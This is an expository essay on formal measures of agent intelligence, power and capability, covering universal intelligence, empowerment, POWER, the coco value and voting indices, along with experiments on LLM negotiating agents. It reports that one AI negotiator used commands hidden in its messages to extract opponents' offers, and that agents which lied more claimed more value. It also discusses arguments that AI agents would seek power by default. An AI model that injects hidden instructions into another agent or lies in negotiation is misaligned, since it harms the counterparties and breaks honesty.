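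A suitable machine can even reverse a ranking. Suppose an agent that always presses the left button has a universal intelligence of 0.1, and a capable learner has 0.6. Suppose also that a trap environment gives the full reward to an agent that only ever presses left, but gives nothing after the first press of the right button. Someone could design a machine on which the one-bit program "0" describes the trap, and every other program is an old program with a 1 in front. The trap gets a weight of 1/2, and everything else keeps half its old weight. The left-presser now scores 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55. If the learner tries the right button first, it gets no reward in the trap and scores 0.30.

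In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) use traps like this to prove that, for any agent a computer can run, some choice of reference machine brings its score as close to the maximum as we like. Another choice can bring AIXI's score close to the minimum. They conclude that this kind of intelligence is "entirely subjective", even though Hutter helped invent the measure.

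Ruling out such contrived machines would require a definition of a natural one, and Leike and Hutter see none in sight. Their theorem concerns the worst case, though, so it doesn't show that intelligence measures based on two ordinary programming languages would rank a person and Deep Blue differently.

Even if people agree on a machine, the weights may be wrong for the purpose. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that performance in environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, about the information in 12 typed characters, almost completely determines the score, even though almost all environments are more complex. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging agents by their decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the weights. This objection seems right to the extent that Occam's razor is advice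 about what to believe. An employer can accept that advice and still care more about one complicated job than about a thousand simple puzzles.

### Tests that contain other agents

Universal intelligence covers games against other agents in principle, because a program can describe an environment with agents in it. But Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2014) point out in *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests* that an environment generated at random will almost never contain social behaviour, so they add the other agents deliberately. To measure an agent's social intelligence, an evaluator puts the agent in one seat of a game, fills the other seats from a pool of agents, and records its average reward. The score is a weighted average over games, seats and line-ups.

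Averaging over seats removes the effect of a lucky position, but the choice of line-ups can still determine the ranking. In Chicken, for example, suppose every driver in the pool either always swerves or always goes straight. If three quarters of them swerve, a straight driver outscores a swerver by 3 to 2.75. If only half swerve, the straight driver scores 2 and the swerver 2.5.

An evaluator might want a pool of socially intelligent agents, but choosing them requires a measure of social intelligence. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo describe an earlier proposal to build the pool in stages, giving better performers more weight at each stage. The result may depend on the first pool. If that pool consists of players who always defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a newcomer who cooperates will score badly and lose weight, even if two such newcomers would do very well together.

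The games must also involve interaction. Suppose two agents solve separate mazes and each receives the average of their rewards. They get the same reward, but neither affects what the other does, so this isn't a social test. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo therefore ask whether changing an agent's companions changes its actions and its rewards. They also check how often three agents form a clear order when they play in pairs, since a cycle among them would make a ranking impossible.

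An earlier paper on the same problem, *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (2012), remarks that if social intelligence is just behaving well among other agents, we "only" need to decide which environments to use. The quotation marks are in the original, and that decision is in fact difficult.

### Empowerment

It is possible to leave out rewards altogether. Empowerment measures how many different futures an agent can reliably select. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, define it as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its later sensor readings, over a fixed period:

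empowerment = max over *p* of I(actions; later observations).

*I* is mutual information, the number of bits that the later observations provide about the actions. It depends on how often the agent takes each action, so the definition uses the action probabilities *p* that maximize it.

When the result of each action is fully predictable, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable results. A passenger in a lift with buttons for eight floors has 3 bits. If seven of the buttons lead to the same floor, only two results are possible, so the passenger has 1 bit. Unreliable controls give less empowerment. A two-way switch that does what the user wants nine times in ten gives 0.53 bits, and one that works half the time gives 0 bits.

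Empowerment measures what an agent could do, whether or not the agent knows how to use that ability. An elevator passenger who presses buttons at random has as much empowerment as one trying to reach a particular floor. Empowerment also counts all distinguishable futures equally, so a button that can start a war gives its owner 1 bit, while a television with 1,024 channels gives 10.

Measured empowerment depends on the time allowed and on how finely the sensors distinguish results. Takahashi and Hayashi, who want to compare machines by empowerment per joule, require evaluators to state both choices first. They describe the results as relative to a benchmark, not universal.

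Other agents can increase or reduce an agent's empowerment. Suppose two people at opposite ends of a corridor each have a switch for the same lamp, and flipping either switch changes whether the lamp is on. If either person leaves their switch alone, the other has full control of the lamp, which is 1 bit. If one person flips their switch at random, the other's control falls to 0 bits.

### POWER and the constant-sum theorem

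POWER, which its authors write in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word, puts rewards back in. It is the best expected reward an agent could get under each possible goal, averaged over a distribution of goals:

POWER = average over goals of (max over actions of expected reward).

For example, suppose the value of each outcome is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, independently of the others. An agent who can reach only one outcome has a POWER of 1/2, because that is the outcome's average value. An agent who can choose between two has a POWER of 2/3, and one who can choose among *n* has *n*/(*n* + 1). Each additional option increases POWER by less than the one before.

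When there are other players, the best available reward depends on what they do. The multi-agent version of POWER that Stavrianos presents holds the other players' strategies fixed. Each player draws a goal, possibly at random, and has a strategy that specifies how to act under each goal. A player's POWER is the average reward from the best response to the others' strategies. Alex Turner first considered assuming that the others would act to minimize the player's reward, but decided that this wasn't right.

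Stavrianos proves that if the players' rewards always add up to a constant *c*, their POWER adds up to at least *c*, with equality exactly when their strategies form an equilibrium. The proof has four steps:

1. Under any goal, a player's best available action earns at least as much as the player's actual strategy.
2. Averaged over goals, each player's POWER is therefore at least as high as the reward the player actually expects.
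3. The expected rewards add up to *c*, so the total POWER is at least *c*.
4. The totals are equal only if no player could do better under any goal that might arise, which is the definition of an equilibrium in this kind of game.

Matching Pennies, where *c* is 0, shows how large the excess can be. Each player has only one goal, so no averaging is needed.

| Row player shows heads | Column player shows heads | Row player's POWER | Column player's POWER | Total |
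|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always** | Always | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **75% of the time** | 60% of the time | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| **50% of the time** | 50% of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first case, the row player already wins every round, and the column player could win every round by switching to tails. Each has the power to win if the other keeps the same strategy, so the total counts the same point twice. Stavrianos gives the example of two chess beginners. A perfect player could beat either of them, so each beginner has the power to win, although only one can. In general, the excess over *c* is the sum of what each player could still gain by changing strategy alone.

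So playing better doesn't increase your own POWER. If the row player in the second case improves from 75% heads to 50%, her POWER stays at 0.2, because it depends only on the column player's strategy. The column player's POWER falls from 0.5 to 0, because she no longer makes a mistake he could exploit. In this game, a player's POWER equals the opponent's exploitability. Ranking the players by POWER in the second case would put the column player first because the row player is playing worse.

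A commenter on Stavrianos's post found the theorem obvious, because better play in such a game makes it harder for opponents to get what they want. Turner replied that he had at first expected the total to be constant for all strategies, which it isn't. The commenter also noted that the definition creates a practical problem, because calculating POWER requires first finding out what the other players will do.

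Stavrianos draws the broader lesson that one player's gain in POWER tends to come at another's expense, which he calls power-scarcity. The theorem supports this only for constant-sum games. When players have identical rewards, he suspects that each has as much POWER as if the others did exactly what that player wanted. This is true only under some condition on how they play. For example, if two friends trying to meet each toss a coin to choose between the station and the market, each has a POWER of 1/2, but it would be 1 if the other's choice were predictable.

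### Where power gives no ranking

Both POWER and universal intelligence need a distribution over goals or environments. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asks how much we can conclude without one. He is motivated by the worry that advanced AI agents would seek power because it helps with almost any goal. If so, we might predict their choices without knowing their goals.

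Tarsney measures power by the lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. One position gives at least as much power as another if every lottery available in the second is also available in the first. An agent that maximizes expected utility will then do at least as well in the first position as in the second, whatever it wants. But this rule can't rank most choices, because they open up some possibilities and close off others.

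Less strict rules can rank more pairs. For example, a rule can treat control over one outcome as equivalent to the same control over another. But Tarsney proves that no rule can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one an agent with random goals is more likely to choose. The proof assumes only that the random goals favour no outcome in advance, rule out no utility function, and always include some preference.

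This version of the counterexample has four outcomes. In the first position, the agent can veto one outcome, which leaves each of the other three with a probability of 1/3. In the second, the agent can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, which leaves each of the other three with 1/6. An easy-to-please agent assigns a utility of 1 to three outcomes and 0 to the fourth. A hard-to-please agent assigns a utility of 1 to one outcome and 0 to the other three.

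| | Veto one outcome | Boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to please** | 1 | 5/6 |
| **Hard to please** | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent with only one bad outcome prefers the veto, which protects it from that outcome, and an agent with only one good outcome prefers the boost, which makes that outcome more likely. A random agent will almost certainly prefer the veto if nearly all goals are of the first kind, and the boost if nearly all are of the second. Which position gives more power therefore depends on the mixture of goals.

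We can still invent a number to rank the two positions. Tarsney considers averaging, over every set of outcomes, the highest probability the agent can give to that set. Both positions score 0.646 on this measure, although the two agents have opposite and definite preferences. POWER gives a definite answer once we supply a distribution of goals, but the ranking depends on that distribution.

The incompleteness matters less near the extremes. An agent that can bring about almost any outcome with near certainty is better placed than almost any other agent, whatever its goals. This is close to the partial ordering that Yudkowsky was willing to accept for agents with different resources.

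Tarsney's framework includes only the agent's own choices and chance events with fixed probabilities, so it has to treat other people's reactions as chance. Under these assumptions, free information never hurts the agent, but it can in Chicken, where the other driver reacts to the agent having it. Having more options is therefore a reliable sign of power only if other agents don't react to the agent having them.

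One agent's power does not always come at the expense of another's. In Tarsney's example, each member of a group ordering pizza has absolute power over the order, because the others are so deferential that they would agree if that member asked for a different topping.

### Capability in delegation games

Measures such as empowerment and POWER describe an agent's opportunities. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) measures how well agents use those opportunities. In a delegation game, several people each hand over their decisions to a machine, and the machines play a game with one another. The results may be bad because a machine has the wrong goals or isn't competent, or because the machines have conflicting goals or cooperate badly.

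To tell these causes apart, Sourbut and colleagues require capability to be independent of alignment. A machine that skilfully pursues a goal its owner dislikes should score high on capability and low on alignment. They prove that their four measures are independent in this way. For any value of one measure between 0 and 1, some game produces that value and leaves the other three unchanged.

They considered measuring capability by the number of strategies available, but rejected this because a player can gain by having fewer, as when a commitment forces an opponent to back down. Instead, they followed Legg and Hutter in asking how well an agent achieves its objectives, whatever they are:

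individual capability = (payoff − lowest available) / (highest available − lowest available).

The lowest and highest available payoffs are the worst and best the agent could have got, given what the others actually did. In one of the paper's examples, two self-driving cars each choose between the autobahn, worth 6, and a road along the beach, worth 2. If both choose the same road, congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 on the autobahn or by 2 on the beach road.

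| | Autobahn | Beach |
|---|---|---|
| **Autobahn** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **Beach** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

When the other car takes the autobahn, a car that does the same gets a utility of 3 and scores 1. A car that takes the beach road gets a utility of 2 and scores 0, and one that tosses a coin to choose scores 0.5. Changing the unit or zero point of a car's utility function doesn't change these scores, so they need no separate normalization.

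The autobahn is the best response to either choice, so two fully capable cars both take it and average 3. If they split up, they would average 4. Collective capability measures how much of this gap they close. For agents who are individually perfect, it is

(average payoff − worst equilibrium average) / (best possible average − worst equilibrium average).

Two cars that both take the autobahn score 0. If they toss a coin each morning to decide which one takes it, they average 4 and score 1. For less capable agents, the calculation starts from the worst average they could reach at their level of individual capability.

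The car that agrees to take the beach road gets 2 when it could have had 3, so on that day its individual capability looks like 0. An observer therefore has to see how the agents behave both alone and together. We could instead include signals and agreements in the game. Defecting would then be the only sensible choice in a true Prisoner's Dilemma, and agents who were good at cooperating would not be in one. Sourbut and colleagues decided against this because it would mix up how well agents work together with whether they want the same things.

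Collective capability does need a common unit, because it averages payoffs across agents. If the first car's payoffs are ten times as large, both cars still prefer the autobahn, but the best possible average is now 31, achieved by always giving the first car the autobahn. The worst equilibrium averages 16.5 and the daily coin toss averages 22, so the coin toss now scores 0.38 instead of 1.

High individual capability doesn't guarantee a good result either. Sourbut and colleagues prove that in some games, perfectly capable agents all get their best possible payoffs, while agents who fall short by any amount can end up close to their worst.

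### Experiments with random games

Sourbut and colleagues tested their measures on randomly generated games, not on AI systems. In one experiment, they varied one measure at a time while holding the others at 0.9. At each step, they generated 25 games with about ten outcomes each and recorded the owners' payoffs. The average payoff rose with each of the four measures. Alignment mattered more than capability, which the researchers attribute to the ease of coordinating in small games. The general pattern also held in games with up to 1,000 outcomes.

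They then tried to estimate the measures from samples of play in 100 random games with 10 to 10,000 outcomes each. Alignment was much easier to estimate than capability, because judging how good a choice was requires knowing what the alternatives would have earned. Agents who always play the same way never reveal this.

One estimate of individual capability divides the agent's payoff by the highest payoff that the data show was available. With enough data, this gives an upper limit on the true score, provided that no payoff is negative. Unlike the true score, the estimate depends on where zero is set on the payoff scale. An agent that got 2 when 4 was available has an estimate of 0.5, but adding 10 to every payoff raises the estimate to 12/14, or about 0.86.

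### Two perfect scores in Chicken

The game of Chicken shows what individual capability leaves out. The table compares individual capability with multi-agent POWER, taking each driver's usual payoffs as the only goal. The row driver's number comes first.

| Play | Payoffs | Individual capability | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row goes straight, column swerves** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 | 4, 2 |
| **Both swerve** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 4, 4 |
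| **Both go straight** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| **Each swerves two times in three** | 2.67, 2.67 | 1, 1 | 2.67, 2.67 |

When the row driver goes straight and the column driver swerves, she gets 4 instead of the 3 she would have got by swerving, and he gets 2 instead of the 0 he would have got by going straight. Neither could have responded better, so both have an individual capability of 1, although she gets twice as much. Their collective capability is also 1, because their average of 3 is the highest possible. Individual capability measures how well a driver responds to the situation, not the leverage that produced it.

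POWER does show the difference, at 4 against 2, but only because it takes the column driver's decision to swerve as given. It doesn't measure whether the row driver caused that decision. If both swerve, each has a POWER of 4, for a total of 8, although their combined payoff is at most 6 in any outcome.

The score also depends on which moves we count as available. If the row driver's steering wheel has come off, she can only go straight, so her highest and lowest available payoffs are the same. Her individual capability is then 1 by Sourbut and colleagues' definition, even if she crashes.

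## Separating joint gain from relative advantage

Most general-sum games mix common interest with conflict. Two firms negotiating a contract both want a profitable deal, but each wants the larger share of the profit. If we could split such a game into a shared part and a contest, we could compare the players' strength in the contest alone, using the methods for zero-sum games. Game theorists have found such a split for two players who can sign binding agreements and pay each other in a currency they both value.

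### Bargaining with threats

*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) describes two hot-dog vendors in a beach town. Every day each vendor takes a cart to the airport, where there are 80 customers, or to the beach, where there are 200. If they choose the same place, they share its customers equally. The first vendor earns $3 per customer and the second earns $1.

| | Airport | Beach |
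|---|---|---|
| **Airport** | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
| **Beach** | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

The beach is the better choice for each vendor whatever the other does, so without an agreement both go there and earn $400 in total. They would earn $680 if only the first vendor went to the beach, but the second would make $80 of that and would want compensation.

In 1953 John Nash proposed that the settlement should depend on what each player could threaten. Each player first names a threat, which is what they will do if the talks fail. The two threats determine a fallback payoff for each player. The players then agree on the outcome that maximizes the product of their gains over the fallback, a rule Nash had introduced in 1950. Since both know how their threats will affect the settlement, choosing a threat is itself a game, and all its equilibria give the same payoffs.

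The rule becomes simple when the players can pay each other. Let *M* be the largest joint payoff, and let *t*₁ and *t*₂ be the fallback payoffs. Two gains with a fixed total have the largest product when they are equal, so each player gets their fallback plus half of what remains:

first player's payoff = *t*₁ + (*M* − *t*₁ − *t*₂)/2 = *M*/2 + (*t*₁ − *t*₂)/2.

The second player gets *M*/2 − (*t*₁ − *t*₂)/2. Threats don't affect *M*, so they affect payoffs only through *t*₁ − *t*₂. The first player wants to raise this difference and the second wants to lower it, so choosing threats is a zero-sum game.

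Both vendors do best by threatening to go to the beach, which gives the first a fallback of $300 and the second a fallback of $100. An equal split of the $680 total would give each vendor $340. Adjusting this by half the difference between the fallbacks, or $100, gives the first vendor $440 and the second $240. To reach this division, the first vendor goes to the beach, earns $600 and pays the second $160.

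### The coco value

Kalai and Kalai turn this reasoning into a way of splitting the game itself. If a cell gives the players *a* and *b*, then

(*a*, *b*) = ((*a* + *b*)/2, (*a* + *b*)/2) + ((*a* − *b*)/2, (*b* − *a*)/2).

The first part is a team game, in which both players always get the same payoff, and the second is zero-sum. The coco value (short for "cooperative-competitive") gives each player the best payoff in the team game, plus or minus the value of the zero-sum game. Kalai and Kalai's longer 2013 article, *Cooperation in Two Person Games Revisited*, reports that all the major theories of bargaining with threats agree on this result when players can make payments.

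Here is a smaller game, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 5, 3 | 2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 2, 1 | 1, 4 |

The largest joint payoff is 5 + 3 = 8, so each player's half is 4. In the zero-sum part, the row player receives half the difference between the payoffs:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 1 |
| **Bottom** | 0.5 | −1.5 |

Top gives the row player 1 whatever the column player does, and bottom always gives less, so the value of this part, which is the row player's advantage, is 1. The coco value is 4 + 1 = 5 for the row player and 4 − 1 = 3 for the column player.

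Now multiply the column player's payoffs by three. If the payoffs are utilities, this changes only the unit, which was arbitrary anyway. The largest joint payoff is now 5 + 9 = 14, and half of it is 7. The zero-sum part becomes:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | −2 | 1 |
| **Bottom** | −0.5 | −5.5 |

The row player's best strategy is to choose top with probability 5/8, which gives about −1.44 against either column. The coco value is therefore about 5.56 for the row player and 8.44 for the column player. The advantage has passed to the column player, although neither player's preferences or options have changed.

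The settlement moves in the opposite direction, leaving the column player worse off even though it has become "stronger". The column player gets 9 from top-left and pays the row player 0.56, which leaves 8.44. In the old unit this is 2.81, less than the 3 of the original settlement.

The split therefore requires payoffs in a common currency. If the payoffs are in dollars, tripling the column player's payoffs means that player earns three times as much, so the result should change. Even then, Kalai and Kalai have to assume that each player values every dollar equally. If a dollar buys one player a meal and makes no difference to the other, the split still compares their dollars correctly, but it doesn't measure how much each player cares about the money.

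Nash's rule doesn't need a common unit when the players can't pay each other. Tripling one player's payoffs triples every product of gains, so the same outcome still has the highest product. For the vendors, that outcome is tossing a coin for the beach each day, which earns them $420 and $140 on average. Because the rule doesn't need a common unit, it is useful for settling disputes between people whose utilities we can't compare, but we can't use it to judge which of them did better.

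Units also matter when people bargain through machines. Sourbut and colleagues prove that perfectly capable machines whose preferences exactly match their owners' will reach an outcome to which no alternative is better for every owner. But that outcome may not maximize the owners' total payoff, because the machines' utilities may give the owners different relative weights.

### What the contest measures

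The first vendor's $100 advantage comes from a higher profit per customer, not from skill. The coco value measures the players' positions assuming both play perfectly, so comparing the skill of two real agents would require them to play the zero-sum part against each other, then play it again with their roles swapped.

A ranking based only on relative advantage would favour players who always defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The coco value also includes the team game, so it is 2 for each player, the payoff from mutual cooperation.

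A skill can also increase the joint gain without changing relative advantage. *Engineering Cooperation in Two-Player Strategic Games* (Kalai and Kalai, 2010) describes another pair of hot-dog sellers. The airport has demand for 80 hot dogs. The beach has demand for 155 on a sunny day, which has a 10% chance, and 30 otherwise. One seller makes $2 per hot dog. The other makes only 20 cents but can forecast the weather perfectly. The coco value is $127 for the productive seller and $55 for the forecaster.

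If nobody could forecast the weather, the same formula would give them $120.25 and $48.25. The forecast is worth $6.75 to each. The productive seller's advantage is $36 with or without it, so anyone who compared the sellers only in the contest would miss the forecaster's skill.

The contest counts the ability to do harm. Suppose a mill can let a river run, which earns the mill 1 and a farm downstream 10, or dam it, which leaves both with nothing. Without bargaining, the mill would let the river run. But it can threaten to build the dam, which would cost the farm 10 and the mill only 1. Each has a coco value of 5.5, so the farm pays the mill 4.5 for doing what it would have done anyway. Kalai and Kalai acknowledge that a player's coco value can be lower than its equilibrium payoff.

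A threat like this works only if the farm believes it. In Chicken, a driver can gain an advantage by losing her steering wheel, because the other driver then knows she can't swerve. The coco value removes this advantage by assuming that both players can commit equally well. The other driver can also commit to going straight unless she pays him, so the coco value is 3 each whether or not she has a wheel.

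An extra strategy never lowers a player's coco value. This is one of five conditions that together imply the formula. The other four are that the players' values add up to the largest total payoff they can reach together, that a player who gets more than the other in every cell also gets a higher value, that adding a constant to a player's payoffs adds the same constant to that player's value, and that adding a mixture of existing strategies doesn't change the values. So the rule that more options can't hurt holds again, but only for players who can make binding agreements.

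### Credit for joint results

If two people carry a sofa together and each gets credit for the whole of it, the sofa is counted twice. In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the credit. If the members of a group join one at a time, each can be credited with what they add when they join. A member's Shapley value is the average of this credit over all possible orders.

Suppose Ann can earn $4 alone, Bob can earn nothing alone, and together they can earn $10. If Ann joins first, she adds $4 and Bob adds $6. If Bob joins first, he adds nothing and Ann adds $10. Each person's Shapley value is the average of what they add in the two orders, which is $7 for Ann and $3 for Bob. These values add up to the $10 they earn together. By the same calculation, the sofa carriers each get half the credit.

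In a strategic game, what a player can earn alone depends on what the others do. One option is to define it as the amount the player can guarantee. In the game whose coco values are 5 and 3, each player can guarantee 2. Dividing the remaining 4 of the joint payoff of 8 equally gives Shapley values of 4 and 4, so the row player's advantage disappears.

The guarantees leave out the payoff a player loses by carrying out a threat. When the row player chooses top, the column player can hold her to 2 only by accepting 0. John Harsanyi modified the Shapley value to account for this loss by measuring how much more a group can earn than the people outside it. *Cooperative strategic games* (2021) traces the key idea to Nash's work on threats and notes that, for two players, the resulting value is the coco value. Harsanyi's version also works for three or more players because it compares every group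 with everyone outside it.

### Power and luck in voting

Voting is a special case, in which a group of voters either has enough votes to win or doesn't. The Shapley–Shubik index lines the voters up in every possible order and records how often each one turns a losing group into a winning one. The Banzhaf index ignores order. It counts the winning groups that would lose if a given voter left, then expresses each voter's count as a share of the total. Suppose three parties hold 100 seats and need 51 to pass a law:

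| Party | Seats | Shapley–Shubik index | Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 50 | 2/3 | 3/5 |
| **B** | 49 | 1/6 | 1/5 |
| **C** | 1 | 1/6 | 1/5 |

Both indices give B no more power than C, because either can provide the votes A needs, and B and C together can't pass anything without A. But the indices differ on how much more power A has, and neither accounts for what the parties want. If A and B refuse to work together, nothing can pass without C.

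The political theorist Brian Barry considered what people want in *Is It Better to Be Powerful or Lucky?* (1980). He defined luck as the chance of getting the outcome you want without trying, and success as the chance of getting it if you do try. The difference between them is decisiveness:

success = luck + decisiveness.

Suppose you sit on a committee of three that decides by majority vote. If you abstain and the others disagree, a coin toss breaks the tie.

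| Your two colleagues | Success | Luck | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Each vote at random** | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| **Always vote together, and agree with you 90% of the time** | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **Always disagree with each other** | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If your colleagues usually agree with you, you get your way more often than if they vote at random, but your own vote rarely changes the result. The sleeping agent that scored 2 bits because another agent shared its tastes was lucky in the same way. Optimization power is meant to measure something closer to decisiveness, which is how much better an agent does by acting than it would by luck alone.

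### Value created and value claimed

Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate supplier deals at scale (MIT Sloan, 2026). Because both sides' gains are in the same currency, researchers can measure how much value two agents create together separately from how much each one claims.

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) defines a party's surplus as its payoff from a deal minus what it would get by walking away, and the "total pie" as the sum of the two surpluses. For example, if a buyer would pay up to $300,000 for a house and the owner would accept as little as $260,000, the pie is $40,000. A price of $270,000 gives the buyer three quarters of it. Haggling over price alone changes only the shares, but negotiators who discuss several issues can enlarge the pie by giving way on whatever matters more to the other side.

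Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for AI negotiators. Every agent negotiated with every other over a chair sale, a home rental and a job offer, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. All the agents ran on GPT-4o mini, so the contest compared instructions rather than models.

Another model rated each set of instructions for warmth and dominance. Warm agents reached more deals, and in the rental and job negotiations they created more value and earned more points for themselves. In negotiations that ended in a deal, however, warm agents earned fewer points than others. Dominant agents earned more, but they and their partners created less value together.

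The agent that was best at claiming value used commands hidden in its messages to make its opponents reveal what they would offer. It ranked in the bottom 4% of entrants on its opponents' ratings of the experience. But an agent can be good at both creating and claiming value. The agent with the best combined results, which prepared a detailed plan before each negotiation, reached a deal 81% of the time and was in the 99th percentile for creating value and the 93rd for claiming it.

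### Stronger models against weaker ones

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models bought and sold personal belongings for 69 of the company's employees, each with $100 to spend. Claude interviewed the employees about what they wanted, and the agents then negotiated without consulting them. Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs, everyone had the stronger Claude Opus 4.5, and in the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. One of the all-Opus runs was real, and people exchanged the goods from its 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total.

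For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was $20.05. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. The extra $27 came from the buyer and did not add to the joint gain.

In the mixed runs, people with Opus also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. This is the closest the experiment came to measuring value created, but the agents were competing for the same items, so Opus may have taken some of those deals from Haiku's users. People with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. Of the 28 who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred the results from Opus and 11 preferred those from Haiku, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

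In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on its sales or prices, although dominant instructions helped agents claim more in the larger competition. Project Deal may have been too small to detect such an effect, or instructions may matter more for a weak model such as GPT-4o mini.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each one, a buyer and a seller had to agree on the quantity of a product and a total payment. Only the buyer knew whether demand was likely to be high or low. This design separates joint gain from relative advantage because the quantity determines the expected joint profit and the payment divides it.

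When GPT-5.2 negotiated with GPT-5 mini, a weaker model from the same family, it took a larger share of the profit but did not significantly increase the total. It took 64.8% as the seller and 52.3% as the buyer, an average of about 59%. The joint profit was 96.8% of the maximum, compared with 96.1% when each model negotiated with a copy of itself.

A model's strength predicted its share of the profit less well when the models came from different companies. The table compares each company's best model in the study. The first column gives the joint profit, as a percentage of the maximum, when the model negotiated with a copy of itself. The other columns give its share of the profit against the other two models.

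| Model | Joint profit with a copy | Share as buyer | Share as seller | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 99.8% | 66.7% | 47.9% | 57.3% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 98.2% | 54.7% | 43.3% | 49.0% |
| **Qwen3-Max** | 98.7% | 60.1% | 27.3% | 43.7% |

Alibaba's Qwen3-Max created slightly more value than GPT-5.2 but claimed the least of the three. When it negotiated with a copy of itself, the buyer took 91.4% of the profit. Its results against other models suggest that this was mainly because it was a weak seller rather than a strong buyer.

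Each agent's instructions also included a discount factor, which set how much its profit shrank with each round of delay. The discount factors affected the shares much more than the models' strength. Buyers took an average of 70.9% of the profit when theirs shrank more slowly than the seller's, and 40.2% when it shrank faster. A company can choose the discount factor when it sets up its agent, so a large share of the profit may reflect that setting rather than bargaining ability.

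### Different rankings for creating and claiming

Liang and Xu divided the nine models into three tiers of strength. Joint profit rose from 91.0% of the maximum in the lowest tier to 96.4% in the middle and 98.9% at the top. In the lowest tier, 19.2% of negotiations ended in a contract that lost money for one side, compared with 0.6% in the middle tier and none at the top. GPT-4o mini, the model behind every agent in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition, had the highest rate, at 36.2%.

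Discounting for delay changes the ranking even for value created. Qwen3-Max took 3.75 rounds on average to reach a deal with itself, the most of any model. After discounting, its joint profit fell from 98.7% of the maximum to 50.8%, below every model in the lowest tier. GPT-5.2, which took 2.68 rounds, kept 76.9%.

Zhu and colleagues found a wider gap between creating and claiming when they tested 13 models on exercises adapted from business-school courses. Each model first negotiated a job offer with a copy of itself, which showed how much of the largest possible pie it could create. Then the models negotiated with one another, and the researchers ranked them by the shares they claimed, after correcting for role and for who spoke first. These are the results for six of the models:

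| Model | Share of possible pie created | Rank for claiming, several issues | Rank for claiming, price only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | 0.960 | 4 | 1 |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 0.953 | 7 | 7 |
| **GPT-5.2** | 0.924 | 8 | 3 |
| **Grok 4.1 Fast** | 0.842 | 2 | 2 |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 0.800 | 1 | 11 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 0.754 | 5 | 6 |

Twenty-three pairs of business students created 87.4% of the possible joint value. Claude Opus 4.5 created significantly less than the students but ranked first for claiming value in negotiations over several issues. It ranked 11th when only price was negotiable. Across the 13 models, the correlation between rankings for creating value and for claiming it in negotiations over several issues is only 0.17.

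Some of these differences are noise, since each model negotiated with a copy of itself at most 20 times. Claude's lead over GPT-5 in negotiations over several issues is also uncertain, and it implies only a 54–46 split of the pie. GPT-5's lead when haggling over a price is much clearer. The fitted ratings imply that GPT-5 would get about 69% of the pie against Claude, apart from any advantage of role or speaking order.

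GPT-5 also claimed 60.3% of the pie when it haggled with business students over the price of a property. In a job negotiation with several issues, it claimed 46.2%, which was not significantly different from half, even though the researchers gave it extra tools for tracking what the other side wanted and planning its own strategy.

The same tools raised the fraction of the available value that Claude and a copy of itself created from 0.800 to 0.903. But when all the models had the tools, Claude fell from first to fourth in claiming value on several issues, because some of its rivals improved more. An agent can get better at reaching good deals and still drop in a ranking that measures only its own share.

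A large share may also depend on dishonesty. In the negotiations over several issues, agents that lied more than their partners tended to claim more, by about 1.9 percentage points for each standard deviation in the difference in lying. This is only a correlation, and an AI judge identified the lies.

*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) gives each of 39 models a single Elo rating for a bargaining game, just as it does for the zero-sum board game Lines of Action. But bargaining is not zero-sum, so an agent can take a smaller share and earn more. An agent that takes 40% of a $100 pie gets $40, while one that takes 60% of a $50 pie gets $30.

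## What capability thresholds in safety frameworks compare

AI developers have to make comparisons of this kind when they decide whether a model needs extra precautions. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's safety framework calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. Examples of these frameworks are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Most of their thresholds name a goal, such as making a known weapon, so evaluators don't have to compare agents that want different things. But the thresholds compare different quantities, and some are much harder to measure than others.

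### Four kinds of threshold

The examples below paraphrase Anthropic's 2026 policy, OpenAI's framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's of September 2025.

| Comparison | Example of a threshold |
|---|---|
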